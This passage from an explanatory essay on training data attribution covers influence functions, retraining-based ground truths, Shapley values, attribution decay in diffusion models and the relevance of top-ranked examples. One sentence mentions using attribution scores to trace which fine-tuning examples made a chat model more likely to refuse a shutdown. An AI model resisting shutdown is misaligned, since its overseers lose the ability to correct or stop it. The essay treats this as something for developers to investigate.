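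Bae and colleagues regard only the last two as errors. The first three arise because the formula estimates something other than the result of retraining, which they call the proximal Bregman response function, or PBRF. In the notation used earlier, it is the θ that minimises

(1/n) Σ Dᵢ(f(xᵢ, θ), f(xᵢ, θ̂)) + ε L(z, θ) + (λ/2) ‖θ − θ̂‖²

where f(x, θ) is the model's output for input x, and ε is −1/n for a deletion. D is a Bregman divergence, which measures how far a new output y has moved from the old output ŷ:

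D(y, ŷ) = L(y) − L(ŷ) − ∇L(ŷ)ᵀ(y − ŷ)

The three-point regression uses half the squared error as its loss, so D is half the squared difference between the two outputs. The PBRF starts from the finished model and raises its loss on the deleted example, while penalising any change in its predictions on the training data or in its parameters.

In the three-point regression, the PBRF without damping gives a slope of 1.00, the same as retraining without the third point. With a damping constant of 5, compared with a total curvature of 14, the slope falls only from 1.64 to 1.32, so the PBRF's result depends partly on a constant that the analyst chose.

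Bae and colleagues tested their account on networks trained on handwritten digits by deleting 20 random training examples, one at a time. The table gives the Spearman correlation between the influence estimates and each of three possible ground truths.

| Network | Retraining from scratch | Retraining from the finished model | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-hidden-layer network | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
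| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

With only 20 deletions, chance often produces correlations of about 0.2 in either direction. Random examples also have smaller effects than the top-ranked ones that Basu and colleagues removed. Still, the contrast between the first and last columns is too large and consistent to be due to chance. In a small language model, the non-convergence gap was the largest of the five.

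Whether this makes influence scores useful depends on who is using them. Bae and colleagues argue that the usual purposes, such as finding mislabelled examples, don't require an exact match with retraining, and that is convincing for a developer. The translator, though, wants to know whether she would have got the loan if the bank's model had been trained without the four defaults. Suppose the model learned from those defaults to mark down self-employed borrowers in general. Retraining without them would raise the credit scores of many such borrowers, but the PBRF penalises broad changes of that kind. It could therefore understate how much the four records lowered her score.

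An auditor might find the PBRF more useful. Computing it requires only some further training of the finished model, and it leaves out the irrelevant effect of training for longer. The auditor could use it to check that the bank had calculated its scores properly, but not to establish what a model trained without those loans would have decided.

### Two runs on the same data

Training usually starts from random parameters and takes the examples in a random order, so two runs on identical data produce different models. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, treat each finished model as one draw from a distribution of possible models. On this view, an example's effect is the difference between the distribution of outputs from training with it and the distribution from training without it.

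Removing training data can change how much outputs vary between training runs, as well as their average. In an artificial regression task, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found that deleting one point shifted the average prediction the most, while deleting the next point shifted it only modestly but made the predictions of different runs spread out much more. On handwritten digits, they used influence functions to choose examples whose removal was predicted to change the spread but barely affect the average, and retraining without those examples had that effect. An ordinary LDS would miss such examples because it tests only predictions of the average.

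They also reinterpret the poor leave-one-out results, writing that "Leave-one-out is not broken, just noisy." As a rough illustration, suppose the translator's credit score varies between training runs with a standard deviation of 5 points, and including one loan in the training data lowers her average score by 1 point. With m runs on each side, the standard error of the difference is 5√(2/m), so the bank would need 200 runs with the loan and 200 without it for the effect to be twice the standard error. A test based on one or two runs would be very unlikely to detect the effect, however accurate the influence score was.

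As part of their case, they prove that, under certain conditions, the derivative obtained by following the whole training run converges to the influence-function formula, apart from a component in directions where the loss is flat. The proof requires the run to settle into a local minimum, with steps that shrink at a suitable rate, but the loss doesn't have to be bowl-shaped. On a small regression task, predictions from the two methods reached a correlation of about 90% late in training. This helps explain why a formula derived for simple models works at all on neural networks, though it is less reassuring about models whose developers stop training well short of a minimum.

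Ilyas and Engstrom make the limit explicit. If f̂ is the predicted output and f the output of a new training run, the expected squared error is

(f̂ − average of f)² + variance of f

A better attribution method can shrink the first term but not the second. They remove the randomness by fixing the starting parameters and the order of the examples. They then ask how this particular model would have turned out if trained on different data, which they call single-model attribution.

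Fixing the randomness suits the translator's case, because one particular model refused her. But it also hides how much the randomness affected the decision. If half of all possible training runs on the same 50,000 loans would have approved her, the choice of starting parameters mattered as much to her case as the loans did, and no list of training examples would show that.

### Removing several examples at once

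The influence score of a group is normally the sum of its members' scores. In *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution*, Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek (2026) point out that this sum ignores interactions between examples, so a list of top scores can fill up with near-duplicates that contribute the same information.

Adding a second copy of the point (3, 6) to the three-point regression shows how large the interaction can be. The prediction at x = 2 is now 3.57. Deleting one copy lowers it by only 0.28, because the other copy still pulls the line upwards. Deleting both lowers it by 1.57, nearly three times the sum of the two single effects. Similarly, the four defaulted loans could each have a negligible leave-one-out effect but together keep the translator below the cutoff. Large datasets contain a lot of this kind of repetition.

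Even without duplicates, the straight-line approximation gets worse as more data is removed. Bae and colleagues found that linearisation error rose sharply with the share of examples removed, and the warm-start gap also grew. *Better Hessians Matter* (Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues, 2025) reports that in earlier work on group deletions, the scores often ranked groups well but could be far off on the size of the effect.

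Tailor and colleagues score a set as a whole, by how much more uncertain a statistical stand-in for the model becomes about the query when the set is missing. In practice they build the set one example at a time, and an example that repeats one already chosen adds little to the score. The score has no sign, so it doesn't separate the loans that hurt the translator from those that helped her. It also doesn't depend directly on the recorded outcomes, so it is a poor tool for finding a repaid loan that a clerk had coded as a default.

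### Accuracy in 2025 and 2026

If the formula estimates something other than the effect of retraining, a more exact Hessian may not help the scores predict that effect. Hong and colleagues tested this on networks small enough to allow an exact Hessian. They used 1,797 tiny images of digits and trained about 5,000 models for each setting, from 100 random halves of the data and 50 random starts. More accurate curvature estimates gave a higher LDS. The full Hessian did about as well as the Gauss-Newton matrix or better. Next came a version of the Gauss-Newton matrix that treats layers separately, then EK-FAC, then K-FAC. All of them did worse on deeper networks.

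The stage of training made a large difference. After ten passes over the data, replacing the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton matrix caused only 3.5% of the total approximation error but about 72% of the total loss in LDS. After 1,000 passes, it caused about 5% of the loss in LDS. This standard replacement is therefore a greater concern for scores computed on a half-trained model. It is unclear how much of this carries over to large models, and Sindlinger and colleagues, citing other work from 2026, see reasons to think that using no Hessian at all is not as poor a choice as it sounds.

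Much larger gains have come from following the training run exactly. MAGIC does this with an algorithm from *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025), which applied it to models of up to 2 billion parameters. When Ilyas and Engstrom removed random 1% subsets from the training data of an image classifier, MAGIC's LDS was 0.96, while existing methods managed about 0.25. On a 2-billion-parameter language model they had fine-tuned to follow instructions, MAGIC's LDS was 0.97 and the older methods did no better than guessing. MAGIC also predicted the sizes of the changes almost exactly, whereas the older methods' predictions were of the wrong order of magnitude. Part of the gap may reflect the fixed random seeds, since the older methods cannot follow one particular run.

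MAGIC's accuracy falls as more data is removed, and each query takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. A single query on the image classifier took only 15 minutes on one graphics processor, less than the older methods needed. But the older methods do most of their work once for all queries, while MAGIC starts again for each one. A bank that refused 500 applicants would need the equivalent of 1,500 to 2,500 training runs to explain every refusal.

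The training procedure must also be smooth, meaning that a slight change in an example's weight changes the derivative only slightly. Many standard procedures aren't. A developer can often find a smooth variant, or can train normally for a few hundred steps and start the analysis from there, but the analysis then leaves out all the data used before that point. The bank would have to plan for this before training its model.

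Chen and colleagues tried to reduce the computation needed. One backward pass through a training run can measure any weighted combination of queries, so they chose 100 combinations and used them to estimate the scores for 500 queries. This took about a fifth of the computation, but with 1% of the data removed, the LDS fell from 0.91 to 0.45 on the image classifier and from 0.995 to 0.55 on a small language model. Their method still beat the other methods that used the same amount of computation.

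Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, looked for the sources of error in methods that use less compute by following the training run only approximately. The most important was that these methods assume plain gradient descent, while developers now almost always train with AdamW, which keeps running averages of past gradients and adjusts the step for each parameter. Accounting for AdamW raised the Spearman correlation from 0.48 to 0.84 for one language model, and from 0.12 to 0.51 for an image classifier.

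The remaining error grew with the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, and with the amount of training that came after the example. For the same image classifier, the corrected method's correlation was 0.79 at the lowest learning rate and 0.09 at a rate 100 times higher. In their 2026 study, Deng and colleagues also propose a way to estimate each score's error without retraining. These estimates correlated with the real errors at 0.83 to 0.89, so a developer could use them to flag the least reliable scores.

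Their ground truth leaves the example out of a single training step rather than all of training, so the results below are not directly comparable with each other.

| Study | Model and stage of training | Data removed | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilyas and Engstrom | Image classifier, full training | Random 1% | 0.96 |
| Chen and colleagues | Image classifier with 10 million parameters, full training | Random 1%; 5% | 0.91; 0.78 |
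| Ilyas and Engstrom | Language model with 2 billion parameters, fine-tuning | Random 1% | 0.97 |
| Chen and colleagues | Language model with 92 million parameters, fine-tuning | Random 1%; 5% | 0.995; 0.996 |
| Deng and colleagues (2026) | Small digit classifiers, full training | One example from one step | 0.09 to 0.79 |
| Deng and colleagues (2026) | GPT-2, continued pretraining | One example from one step | 0.73 to 0.84 |
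| Deng and colleagues (2026) | Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters, fine-tuning | One example from one step | 0.28 to 0.67 |

The evidence is strongest for simple models. Bae and colleagues found that all five sources of discrepancy between the scores and the effect of retraining were small for logistic regression with weight decay on two medical datasets. If the bank uses such a model, it has good reason to expect faithful scores for individual loans, and retraining takes little enough compute that the bank could check the top few.

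For neural networks trained from scratch, the best results come from image classifiers with around 10 million parameters, trained with a suitably smooth procedure. The near-perfect results for language models all come from fine-tuning. Those runs are short and start from a fixed pretrained model, so the scores cover only the fine-tuning examples, not pretraining texts such as the Hal scene. A developer could use the scores to investigate which instruction examples made a chat model more likely to refuse a shutdown. None of these studies checked scores against retraining for the full pretraining of a large language model. The approximate methods are also most at risk of error in pretraining, because error can build up over the hundreds of thousands of steps that may follow an early text.

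## Outputs that depend on no single training example

Even scores that predict retraining perfectly can be zero for every example. Suppose ten documents in a language model's training text give the year a certain bridge opened, and any one of them is enough for the model to learn it. If the developer deletes one document and retrains, the model still gives the right year, though it would not if all ten were deleted. Each document therefore has a leave-one-out effect of zero, and a list of influential documents would be empty.

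*Integrated Influence* (2025) explains the problem by dividing an example's contribution into information that only it contains and information it shares with other examples. Deleting one example removes only the information unique to it.

### Dividing the credit

The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing a group's winnings among its members, handles this case better. Imagine adding the documents to the training set one at a time, in random order, and retraining after each addition. A document's Shapley value is the average change in the result when it arrives, taken over every possible order. If v(S) is the result of training on a set of documents S, and there are n documents in all, the value of document i is

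φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the documents in S arrive before i.

In the bridge example, v is 1 if the model gives the right year and 0 if it doesn't. Only the first of the ten documents added changes the answer, and each document comes first in a tenth of the orders, so each has a value of 1/10. In the formula, the only nonzero term is the one where S is empty, which equals 0! × 9!/10! = 1/10. The ten values add up to 1, which is the effect of removing all ten documents together.

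*Constraint-Data-Value-Maximization* (2026) shows the same contrast on a toy dataset of eight points in clusters. Deleting one point from a cluster of two or more left the classifier's decisions unchanged, so only the point that formed a cluster by itself had a leave-one-out effect. That point also had the highest Shapley value. The other points still had Shapley values above zero, but these were smaller for points in larger clusters.

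Computing Shapley values exactly requires a separate training run for every subset of the documents. Ten documents have 1,024 subsets, and a thousand have about 10³⁰¹. Researchers can sample the subsets, but even a sample takes many runs. The values also depend on what counts as one contributor. If one author wrote the first document about the bridge and a copyist posted the other nine, the copyist gets nine tenths of the credit when the units are documents and half when the units are people. The formula doesn't determine which unit to use, so whoever applies it has to choose on other grounds.

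### Switching off the parts that saw an image

Testing whether real models behave like the bridge example would normally require a separate training run for every training example. Dai and Gifford (2026) found a way to avoid this in *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable*. They worked with diffusion models, which generate images by starting from random noise and removing it step by step.

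Each of their models is an ensemble of diffusion models, called components, which they trained independently on different but overlapping subsets of the data. At each step of generating an image, the ensemble averages the components' predictions. To remove a training image's influence, they switch off every component trained on it and generate the picture with the rest.

The slices have to be chosen so that removing one image doesn't remove another as well. Dai and Gifford give each image a code of 0s and 1s, with one digit for each component, and a component trains on the image if its digit is 1. With four components, six images could have the codes 1100, 1010, 1001, 0110, 0101 and 0011. Removing the image with code 1100 means switching off the first two components. Every code has two 1s and no two codes match, so each of the other images was still used to train at least one of the last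 two components.

The number of possible codes grows very quickly with the number of components. Most of the ensembles in *Ablation Based Counterfactuals* (Dai and Gifford, 2024), an earlier version of the work, had 22 components, each trained on about half the data. That allows 705,432 codes, so 22 training runs can replace hundreds of thousands.

The researchers generate a picture, then generate it again with the same random noise and prompt, leaving out a different unit of training data each time. They define the counterfactual radius as the distance between the original and the version that differs most from it. If the radius is small, the picture would have looked much the same whichever unit was left out.

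### More data, less dependence

Dai and Gifford trained 24 ensembles on between 256 and 162,770 images from seven public datasets, which included handwritten digits, celebrity photographs and paintings. For each ensemble, they generated 25 to 100 pictures and averaged the radii. The average fell as the training set grew, roughly following an inverse power law, so each tenfold increase in data shrank it by about the same factor. They call this attribution decay. The power law fit well when they measured differences pixel by pixel (an R² of 0.85, where 1 is perfect) and less well when they used an image-recognition model to measure differences in content (0.59).

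A unit was a single image in 16 of the ensembles, every photograph of one person in six, and every work by one artist in two. The radius fell for all three kinds of unit.

The evidence on artists is the most limited, because it compares only two ensembles trained on different collections, one of 1,336 artworks by 744 artists and the other of 50,000 artworks. Some of the difference between the two could come from the kind of art in each collection, or from the quality of the models, since the ensemble trained on the smaller collection produced noticeably blurrier pictures.

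The radius falls as the training set grows, and the shrinking share of the data that each image represents can't fully explain this. Dai and Gifford divided the handwritten digits into 96 units and removed one unit at a time, so each removal took out about the same share of the training set whatever its size. That meant about three digits from a set of 256 and about 85 from a set of 8,192. The radius still fell with larger sets.

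They also found decay in ensembles that followed text prompts, in ensembles trained on each image the same number of times, and when they measured similarity in two other ways.

A more serious worry is that switching off components to remove an image's influence completely also halves the size of the ensemble. The result may therefore differ from what all 22 components would produce if trained without that image. This makes the small radii more impressive, since the picture barely changes even with half the model removed. It also makes the trend harder to interpret, because components trained on more data probably agree with each other more, in which case switching off half of them would matter less regardless of which image the researchers wanted to remove.

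Dai and Gifford therefore repeated the test with ordinary diffusion models. They trained 1,282 from scratch: one on a set of 256 handwritten digits, one on a set of 1,024, and the rest on one of these sets with a single digit left out. The radius was again smaller for the larger set. This is good evidence that the ensembles don't create the effect, but the test covers only a fourfold increase in data, on tiny greyscale images. Commercial image generators train on up to about a billion images, thousands of times more than the largest ensemble was trained on.

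In the strictest test, a picture counted only if it didn't change at all. In ordinary images some pixel nearly always changes slightly, so the researchers used images of digits whose pixels were either black or white. Of 3,731 generated pictures, 14 were identical in every version.

According to the 2024 account, this test divided 59,984 training images into 190 groups of about 316 each, and removing any one group would have left each of the 14 pictures unchanged. But each component in this ensemble was trained on only about a tenth of the data, so removing a group switched off two of the 20 components instead of half of them. The 14 pictures show that an output can depend on no single group, but they make up only 0.4% of the total, which suggests that such outputs are rare.

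### How far the finding extends

Dai and Gifford conjecture that decay happens because the features a model needs appear repeatedly in a large dataset. Koh and Liang's hospital model is an opposite case that fits this idea, since its four child patients were both rare and very influential. If the conjecture is right, removing near-duplicates from a dataset might make outputs easier to attribute, though the researchers didn't test this.

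The conjecture also suggests that language models should show decay, since redundancy is a property of the data. Nobody has established that they do, and MIT's announcement of the study, *When AI art has no author* (2026), calls it an open question. Direct tests take a lot of computation even on a small scale. *LoRIF* (2026) used 2,550 training runs of a small language model to measure the effects of deleting 50 passages, one at a time, from a set of 1,024, largely because it repeated each deletion with 50 different random seeds.

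A very small effect is also different from no effect. Mlodozeniec and colleagues retrained a small network many times with individual examples left out, and found tiny but real differences in its average output. Whether a tiny effect matters depends on the output. Nobody would notice a slight change of colour in a generated portrait. But a loan decision has a cutoff, and if the translator was a hundredth of a point short of it, one record among 50,000 could have changed the outcome.

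Memorised images are an exception to the general pattern because they can still be traced. Dai and Gifford cite earlier work in which a commercial-scale model reproduced near-copies of its training images at a rate of around one in a million. A company could screen its output by generating pictures until one had a low enough radius, and the researchers discuss what that could mean for copyright.

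### When the closest match is the wrong answer

People who suspect that a generated picture draws on someone's work usually look for the training image it most resembles. Dai and Gifford tested this method on their ensembles. They found the training image nearest to a generated picture, removed the unit that image belonged to, and generated the picture again. If the new picture's nearest match still came from the removed unit, they counted the attribution as false, because the model could produce the resemblance without being trained on the image.

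An ensemble trained on 1,336 artworks produced a picture whose closest match was *Man in Prayer*, a 15th-century painting by Robert Campin or Rogier van der Weyden. Without Campin's work, the ensemble produced a clearly different picture. Another ensemble, trained on 50,000 artworks, produced a picture closest to an 18th-century landscape by Thomas Jones, and removing everything by Jones left the picture largely unchanged.

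Some matches change by chance, so the researchers also removed units at random. Their false attribution rate is

p₁ / p₂

where p₁ is the probability that the match stays the same after they remove the matched unit, and p₂ is the probability that it stays the same after they remove a random other unit. If the match survives in 60 of 100 pictures when they remove the matched unit and in 80 of 100 when they remove a random one, the rate is 75%. They measured it on 62 ensembles trained on digits and 62 trained on small pictures of clothing. In both series, it rose almost steadily with the size of the training set, though at different speeds.

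This is a strong reason to doubt that a side-by-side comparison proves a model needed a particular image, and it also counts against using an embedding search to measure influence. However, the rate treats an attribution as correct only if removing the unit makes a difference. In the bridge example, naming any one of the ten documents would be wrong by this standard, even though the model learned the year only from those documents.

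### Whether "not needed" means "not responsible"

Dai concludes in the MIT announcement that if removing each piece of data in turn leaves the output unchanged, "it doesn't make much sense to attribute the output to any one of them."

This inference has a well-known problem, which philosophers call overdetermination. Suppose two fires, each big enough to destroy a house, merge and burn it down. Removing just one fire would not have saved the house, so Dai's reasoning implies that neither is to blame. That can't be right, since nothing else burned the house.

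Dai and Gifford cite the philosopher David Lewis, whose paper *Causation* (1973) analysed causes in terms of what would have happened without them. But Lewis considered this kind of dependence sufficient for causation, not necessary. He also set aside cases where two factors have an equal claim to be the cause, saying he had no firm opinions about them. So under his theory, the fact that a picture didn't depend on an image doesn't show that the image wasn't a cause of the picture.

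Some legal scholars prefer a test designed for such cases. Under the NESS test, which Richard Wright developed in the 1980s from earlier work by Hart and Honoré, something is a cause if it was a necessary element of a sufficient set of conditions that actually held. The fourth document about the bridge, the training procedure and all the unrelated text are together enough for the model to learn the year, even without the other nine documents. If the fourth document is also removed, what remains is not enough. The fourth document was therefore a cause, and by the same argument so were the other nine.

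I think the NESS test gives the right answer for ten documents, but it is too permissive for a billion images. An image passes if adding it to some subset of the dataset would have changed the result, so a vast number of images might pass for a single portrait. The Shapley value is more informative because it averages an example's effect over all subsets, so it can rank the examples that pass the NESS test. But when a million images share the credit equally, the ranking doesn't help an artist who wants to know whether her work mattered.

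Decay also does not reduce the responsibility of whoever assembled the dataset. If the translator's four defaulted loans were redundant, the bank could truthfully tell her that no single one of them had led to the refusal. But together they did, and the bank chose to train on them. In *‘Attribution decay’ complicates the picture of AI-generated images, scientists find* (Yavuz, 2026), Dai accepts a version of this point. Asked whether the finding excuses AI companies, Dai replied that if every artwork were taken out, "obviously the model wouldn't exist."

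A work can also remain in the training data after a file of it is removed. Kaptur's *can ai images be traced back to their sources*, a commentary for people who license photographs, points out that a famous painting survives in reproductions, crops and descriptions. Removing everything filed under the painter's name wouldn't remove those.

### Attributing an output to a group

Dai and Gifford state that their findings don't rule out attribution to larger groups of examples. They also explain why other researchers keep reporting successful attribution methods. Those researchers usually test a method by removing a large set of influential examples at once, which can change a picture even if removing any one of them would not.

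*Training Data Attribution in Diffusion Models via Mirrored Unlearning and Noise-Consistent Skew* (Serrà, Goswami and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment at Sony AI. The researchers retrained an image generator without a random 40% of its training images, and from the same random noise it produced pictures strikingly similar to the original model's. They then took 20 generated pictures, used their scoring method to find the 2% of training images it rated most influential for each one, and retrained without all of those images. This removed at most 40% of the data, but the pictures changed much more than they had after the random removal.

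The method averaged 0.90 on CIFAR-10, 0.84 on paintings and 0.76 on captioned photographs, on a scale where 0.5 means that removing the training images it selected changed the output no more than removing random ones, and 1 means that it changed the output more every time. For CIFAR-10, though, 2% of the training set is 1,000 images per picture, which is a long list to give someone as an explanation.

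A group with a name, such as an artistic style, would be easier to understand. Murata, Takida and colleagues (2026), in *GUDA*, score such groups by unlearning, a short period of extra training that makes a finished model behave as if it had never seen certain data. They make one copy of the model for each group. In each copy, they redirect the model's predictions for the unwanted group towards those suited to the remaining data, while holding its other predictions steady. A group's score for a picture x is then

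ELBO(x; full model) − ELBO(x; model without the group)

where the ELBO is a computable lower bound on the logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the picture. A high score means that the picture is much harder to account for without the group.

Murata and colleagues compared the results with those from actual retraining. The table shows how often each method picked the same top group as retraining, among the ten object classes of CIFAR-10 and among 16 artistic styles.

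| Method | Same top class | Time | Same top style | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GUDA | 72.7% | 2 hours | 45.6% | 9 hours |
| DAS, a gradient method | 71.6% | 35 hours | not tested | not tested |
| Image similarity | 66.2% | under a minute | 33.8% | under a minute |
| Earlier unlearning method | not tested | not tested | 4.7% | 159 hours |
| Guessing | 10% | none | 6.3% | none |
| Retraining without each group | reference | 208 hours | reference | 46 hours |

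GUDA is about 100 times faster than retraining in the CIFAR-10 test and about five times faster in the styles test. But it misidentifies the most important style more than half the time, and its rankings are weaker below the top of the list, with a Spearman correlation of about 0.25 across all groups in both tests. The styles test started from Stable Diffusion, a model already trained on a huge collection of images. Retraining without a style therefore removed that style only from the fine-tuning data, and the model may have learned something similar beforehand.

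Groups can be redundant too. If five of the documents about the bridge came from one publisher and five from another, removing either publisher would leave the answer unchanged, so both would score zero. An analyst has to choose groups that keep the redundant examples together, which requires some idea in advance of which examples those are. GUDA also requires groups that don't overlap, but a painting can belong to a style, a period and an artist at once.

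Having a program sort the images into clusters avoids choosing the groups by hand, but the results can still be unstable. *Tracing Generated Samples to Training-Data Clusters in Flow-Matching Models* (2026), which studies close relatives of diffusion models, reports that the ranking of clusters changed when the researchers retrained the model with a different random seed. Some pictures may have no single most influential cluster.

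## Whether the top-ranked examples are relevant to the output

The formula for an influence score doesn't include what a training example is about, so the top-ranked examples can look unrelated to the output even if retraining would confirm every score. It also happens that a passage stating exactly the same thing as the output contributed almost nothing to it.

Suppose a language model completes "The Munich Symphony Orchestra comes from" with "Germany". Every training passage where the model had to predict the word "Germany" may have made that word slightly more likely, even if the passage was about football. Passages about orchestras from other countries may also have helped, by teaching the model that this kind of sentence ends with the name of a country. Removing enough of these passages from the training data could change the answer, even though none of them mentions the orchestra.

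A passage that does name the orchestra and its country may score close to zero because the model already predicts the fact with high probability. Training raises the correct next word's score with a strength of 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that word. The strength is 0.5 when p = 0.5, but only 0.01 when p = 0.99. Most influence methods compute gradients on the finished model, so a passage that the model learned from early in training can look unimportant by the end. Chang and colleagues call this saturation, and suspect that it lets weaker matches rank at the top for very common facts.

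To measure how often the top-ranked examples are relevant, researchers have to know beforehand which training examples taught the model to produce the output, and they usually don't.

### Taking the evidence out

Sindlinger and colleagues, at the IT University of Copenhagen, got round this in November 2026 with a controlled experiment:

1. They chose a property, such as the correct use of "himself", and separated the training sentences that had it from those that didn't.
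2. They trained one model on all the sentences and another on only those without the property. They kept the queries that the full model got right and the other model got wrong, on the grounds that the full model must have learned these from the missing sentences.
3. They computed influence scores on the full model and counted how many of the ten top-ranked sentences had the property.

The models followed the design of GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. Those trained on 1.3 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) or fewer had 125 million parameters, and those trained on the largest set, of 5.6 billion tokens, had 356 million. The team compared gradient similarity, TrackStar and K-FAC, and normalised the scores in all three. Each search covered a sample of about 5 million training sentences.

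For grammar, each query was a pair of sentences that differed in one respect, such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself". A model got the pair right if it gave the correct sentence a higher probability. The researchers scored each training sentence z by its influence on the correct sentence minus its influence on the incorrect one:

ΔI(z) = I(z, correct) − I(z, incorrect)

The subtraction cancels whatever the two sentences share, such as the boy and the hurting, and leaves the influence on the choice of pronoun.

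Removing the evidence clearly lowered accuracy on three of the four patterns. With the largest training set, accuracy on reflexive pronouns such as "himself" fell from 75% to 50%, the level expected from guessing. It fell from 86% to 54% for words like "anymore" that need a negative or a question, and from 59% to 45% for questions that begin with "which". For sentences like "There are few cars", it fell only from 98% to 91%, probably because the filter missed some examples and the pattern is easy to learn.

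The table gives the share of the ten top-ranked sentences that had the property, for the model with the largest training set.

| Pattern | Pairs tested | Gradient similarity | TrackStar | K-FAC | Word overlap (BM25) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "There are few cars" | 69 | 77% | 78% | 86% | below K-FAC |
| "I'm not playing anymore" | 33 | 35% | 45% | 51% | below K-FAC |
| "Which girls ran?" | 191 | 37% | 15% | 50% | level with K-FAC |
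| "The boy hurt himself" | 354 | 12% | 20% | 30% | 100% |

K-FAC did best of the three on every pattern, but its results ranged from 30% to 86%. A developer who tested it only on sentences like "There are few cars" would be far too confident in it.

The perfect score for word overlap on "himself" is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers had identified the relevant sentences by searching for reflexive pronouns. A search for sentences containing "himself" was therefore almost certain to return relevant ones. Shared words also account for much of K-FAC's success, since 79% to 99% of its correct hits, depending on the pattern, contained the query's key word.

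Some of the misses may come from flaws in the test. Of the 1,000 pairs on reflexives, 354 went from right to wrong when the evidence was missing, but 103 went from wrong to right. The two models saw their data in different orders, and the team trained each only once, so chance may have caused those 103 changes. If so, it probably caused some of the 354 as well, and for those pairs there was no reason to expect the missing sentences at the top of the list. The filter for "which" questions also made mistakes. In a hand-checked sample, 38% of the sentences it selected were wrong.

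The results also depend on how a right answer is defined. The researchers compared the total probability of each sentence, which favours shorter ones. When they corrected for length, K-FAC's result for reflexives rose from 30% to 46%, while its result for words like "anymore" fell from 51% to 28%, with only eight pairs left to test. The order of the three methods hardly changed, so the comparison between them is more reliable than any single percentage.

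An investigator outside the laboratory usually has an output but no matching incorrect one to compare it with. Ranking by the correct sentence alone worked about as well for "There are few cars" and for "which" questions, but did much worse for reflexives and words like "anymore". A bank could create a comparison for the translator by running her application twice, once as she submitted it and once with "employed" in place of "self-employed". Subtracting one set of influence scores from the other would identify the loans that bear on her type of work and remove those that only resemble hers in income or debts.

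### Tracing facts

Facts look like an easier case, because a sentence either states that Warsaw is the capital of Poland or it doesn't. Sindlinger and colleagues took their facts from a benchmark that phrases each one in three ways and offers 5 to 60 possible answers. They counted a model as knowing a fact if it ranked the right answer first for all three phrasings. They then removed every sentence that named both parts of the fact, and sentences that named only one part if that name was fairly uncommon.

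A model trained on Wikipedia gave correct answers for 659 of the facts tested, and a model trained without the sentences about those facts still gave correct answers for 398 of them. The filter that removed the sentences may have missed some ways of writing a name, and a model can sometimes guess the most common answer. Still, for about 60% of the facts, the model didn't need the sentences that anyone would have cited as the source.

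For the other 261 facts, at most 26% of the ten top-ranked sentences named both parts of the fact, such as Warsaw and Poland. The best result for a model trained on Common Corpus, a collection of freely licensed text, was 35%, on 52 facts. Both figures are far better than chance, since the sentences removed for all the facts together made up about 1% of each corpus. But a reader who checked the ten sentences for a fact would usually find that six or more didn't name both parts.

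The researchers examined the sentences that K-FAC ranked highest instead for the Wikipedia model. About 66% named only one of the two parts, and 19% named both. Fragments without a verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23," made up 22% of the total, overlapping with the other groups. The researchers attribute the fragments' high rank to normalisation, which gives a single name more weight in a very short text. The fragments therefore rank highly partly because of the scoring formula, and not because the model learned anything special from them.

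Chang and colleagues had earlier compared relevance with influence in the much larger model to which they applied TrackStar. For each of 5,415 facts, they searched the model's whole training corpus and examined the ten top-ranked passages. To assess relevance, they used another language model to judge whether any of the passages stated the fact. To assess influence, they measured how much the probability of the right answer rose, on average, when they trained the finished model for one more step on a retrieved passage.

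| Method | Facts with a supporting passage in the top ten | Average rise in the answer's probability |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap (BM25) | 85% | 0.83% |
| Gecko embeddings | 83% | 0.54% |
| TrackStar | 52% | 2.11% |
| Gradients without normalisation or Hessian | 2% | 0.04% |

TrackStar was better than an ordinary search engine at finding text that influences the model's output, but worse at finding text that states the fact. In a smaller test on Wikipedia sentences, TrackStar's choices raised the probability of the model stating the fact by 0.90%, while sentences already known to state the fact raised it by only 0.52%.

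That contrast is real, but the extra training step favours TrackStar. The step measures how much a passage would change the model now, which is close to what a gradient score estimates. It doesn't measure how much the passage changed the model when it first appeared in training. A sentence that taught the model the fact halfway through training would do badly on this test for the same reason that it gets a low influence score.

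The passages on these lists vary in relevance. For the Munich Symphony Orchestra, the top passage was a catalogue entry for a recording by the Amsterdam Baroque Orchestra. For the fact that Cadillac began in Detroit, the top passage was a blurb for a podcast about comics and video games. Chang and colleagues regard this second result as plain noise. They found that long or repetitive passages often cause such errors, because many slight similarities can add up to a high score.

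An odd result can also be informative. The model correctly gave Addis Ababa as the place where a man named Alemayehu Shumye died, but the top-ranked passage was about another Alemayehu, a professor of political science in California. The answer was probably a guess based on the man's Ethiopian name. A search engine that returned his obituary would have hidden the guess by making the answer look like knowledge.

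Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, studied two commercial Cohere models with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. They ranked 5 million training documents by their influence on the models' answers to 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematical ones. The top 500 documents contained the answer to 55% of the factual questions for the smaller model and 30% for the larger one. The 5 million documents were a small part of the training text, so some documents that gave the answer may have been left out of the ranking.

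For the mathematical questions, the answers almost never appeared in the top 500 documents, even when they were elsewhere in the sample. The top documents tended to show how to solve that type of problem, in formulas or code. A document that influenced the answer to one question about the slope of a line usually had a similar influence on slope questions with different numbers. By contrast, each factual question had a largely separate set of influential documents.

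Whether the top-ranked examples are relevant depends on the kind of output they are meant to explain. A worked example with different numbers is relevant to a calculation, so a list without the answer is what one would hope to see if the model had learned a method. But a page about another orchestra is poor evidence of where a model learned about the one in Munich.

### Whether indirect evidence is the real evidence

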